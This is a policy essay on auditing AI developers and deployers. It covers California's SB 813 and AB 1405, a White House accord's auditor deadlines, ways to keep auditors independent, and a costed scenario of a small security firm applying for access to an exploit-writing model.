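Governor Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the text of the first, which lets a state agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and selection criteria, so none has been designated yet. Applicants will have to explain their methods and demonstrate their expertise. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an auditor that misrepresents its findings, has a conflict of interest or has a lapse in its own cybersecurity.

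No company has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The California State Assembly analysed a stronger draft with a new state commission and two levels of safety standards, but neither is in the final law.

AB 1405 covers a broader group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors must avoid financial ties that could affect their judgement and can't negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

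Registration identifies an auditor but doesn't show that it is competent. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft for this reason, arguing that a register without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", as Citizen Portal reported from a hearing. SB 813 partly answers the objection by calling for evidence of expertise, but only from auditors who seek the designation.

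The White House accord has much earlier dates. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each of the six companies should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will introduce its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). So a company may hire its auditor a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. CNA reports no date for the auditor's first findings.

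The accord's auditors will examine developers. California's laws concern AI systems and the auditors who assess them. SB 813 mentions companies that deploy AI, but it contains no method for checking whether a deployer screens its customers or vets its staff. Using any of these auditors to approve deployers would extend their role and require different skills, because someone who is good at testing whether a model misbehaves may know little about spotting a fake hospital. An ordinary security auditor might do that job better.

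### Keeping the auditors honest

SB 813 lets auditors charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but auditors are still under pressure to be lenient, because a strict auditor may not be hired again next year and may lose other clients who hear that it is strict.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because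 the changes were made together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Smokestack emissions are also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's customer checks.

A trusted-deployer scheme could copy all three measures. The developer should not assign the auditors, because auditors would then have a reason to please it by failing its rivals. The scheme could also publish how many applicants each auditor passes and how many of those later have serious incidents. An auditor that passes nearly everyone may have good applicants, but if the firms it approves also have twice as many incidents as other approved firms, the scheme should stop sending it work.

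There may also be too few auditors. Suppose 300 deployers each need a yearly audit that takes a team four weeks. A team can do about 12 audits a year, so the scheme needs 25 teams. With only ten, firms would wait more than two years on average between audits, and auditors could raise their prices. FedRAMP decided to require its assessors to complete at least two assessments every two years to keep their recognition. This keeps their skills fresh, but a new auditor could lose recognition because established ones got all the work. Assigning audits at random would give new auditors a share of them.

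Assessors could also come from research centres that the US government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. These centres have secure premises and don't depend on AI companies for money. However, the proposal has them assess models rather than deployers. They would also be less independent of the government than of the industry, because the Defense Department holds their contracts and includes the NSA, whose decisions they would be checking.

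### A 20-person company that wants to serve hospitals

Suppose a security company with 20 employees has annual sales of $4 million and a profit of $600,000. It already tests hospitals' networks and wants to use a restricted model that can write exploits. Its own staff would operate the model through an API, and the hospitals would get only a report. Its region has 600 hospitals on three-year contracts, so about 17 choose a supplier each month. These figures are invented.

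Under a closed list, the company has no formal way to apply. Fortune (2026) described the early partners for Mythos as a small group "such as big tech companies and banks", and this company is neither. It emails the developer's sales team and asks a former colleague for an introduction, but gets no decision. It can't tell whether it failed a check or was never reviewed. After six months, 100 hospitals have renewed or signed contracts, and a large competitor on the list could offer all of them a service that the small company couldn't match.

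Under the design above, the company reads the criteria and sees that its plan needs the middle tier. It submits a recent SOC 2 report, which its hospital customers had already demanded, and a week later it can use the model to scan code. The scheme assigns an auditor to assess the company for permission to write exploits. The auditor tries to break into the company's systems and fails. It also places an order while posing as a hospital manager, using an email address one letter different from the real one, and the company's sales staff accept it.

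On day 30 the scheme refuses the application. Its letter gives two reasons: the company doesn't confirm that a customer has authority over the network, and it has nobody watching its own systems at night. The company fixes the customer check by phoning each hospital on a number from a public register and getting a signed authorisation. It appeals the other point because it will work from a shared facility that has guards and monitoring all night, and the reviewer agrees. The auditor repeats the customer test with a different story, and the company is admitted on day 50. By then about 27 hospitals have chosen a supplier.

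| | Closed list | Open scheme |
|---|---|---|
| First access to the model | None | Code scanning after 7 days |
| Decision on writing exploits | No date | Refusal on day 30, admission on day 50 |
| Reasons and appeal | None | Written reasons and an outside reviewer |
| Hospital contracts decided before admission | 100 in the first six months, and rising | About 27 |
| First-year cost of validation | Nothing, except time spent lobbying | $106,000 |

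The $106,000 consists of $30,000 for half of the audit, $36,000 for the shared facility and $40,000 of staff time. This is about 18% of the company's profit. If the company had to pay the full $60,000 for the audit and spend $400,000 on its own secure premises and night staff, the total, including the same $40,000 of staff time, would be $500,000, or 83% of its profit, and it might sensibly decide not to apply.

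Admitting this company adds a risk that the closed list avoids, because someone could steal its credentials or bribe an employee. The scheme can keep that risk small by approving only six named employees and ten hospitals to start with. The facility lets the model connect only to network addresses that those hospitals have confirmed, so a thief would have to get past the facility's controls to attack anyone else. The ten hospitals would still be exposed, so the company also has to agree with each one which equipment to leave alone, such as infusion pumps, because a test that stops a pump could kill a patient.

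Anthropic's current programme lies between these two cases. The company could apply under published rules, but if Anthropic refused the application, the company would have no outside reviewer to appeal to.
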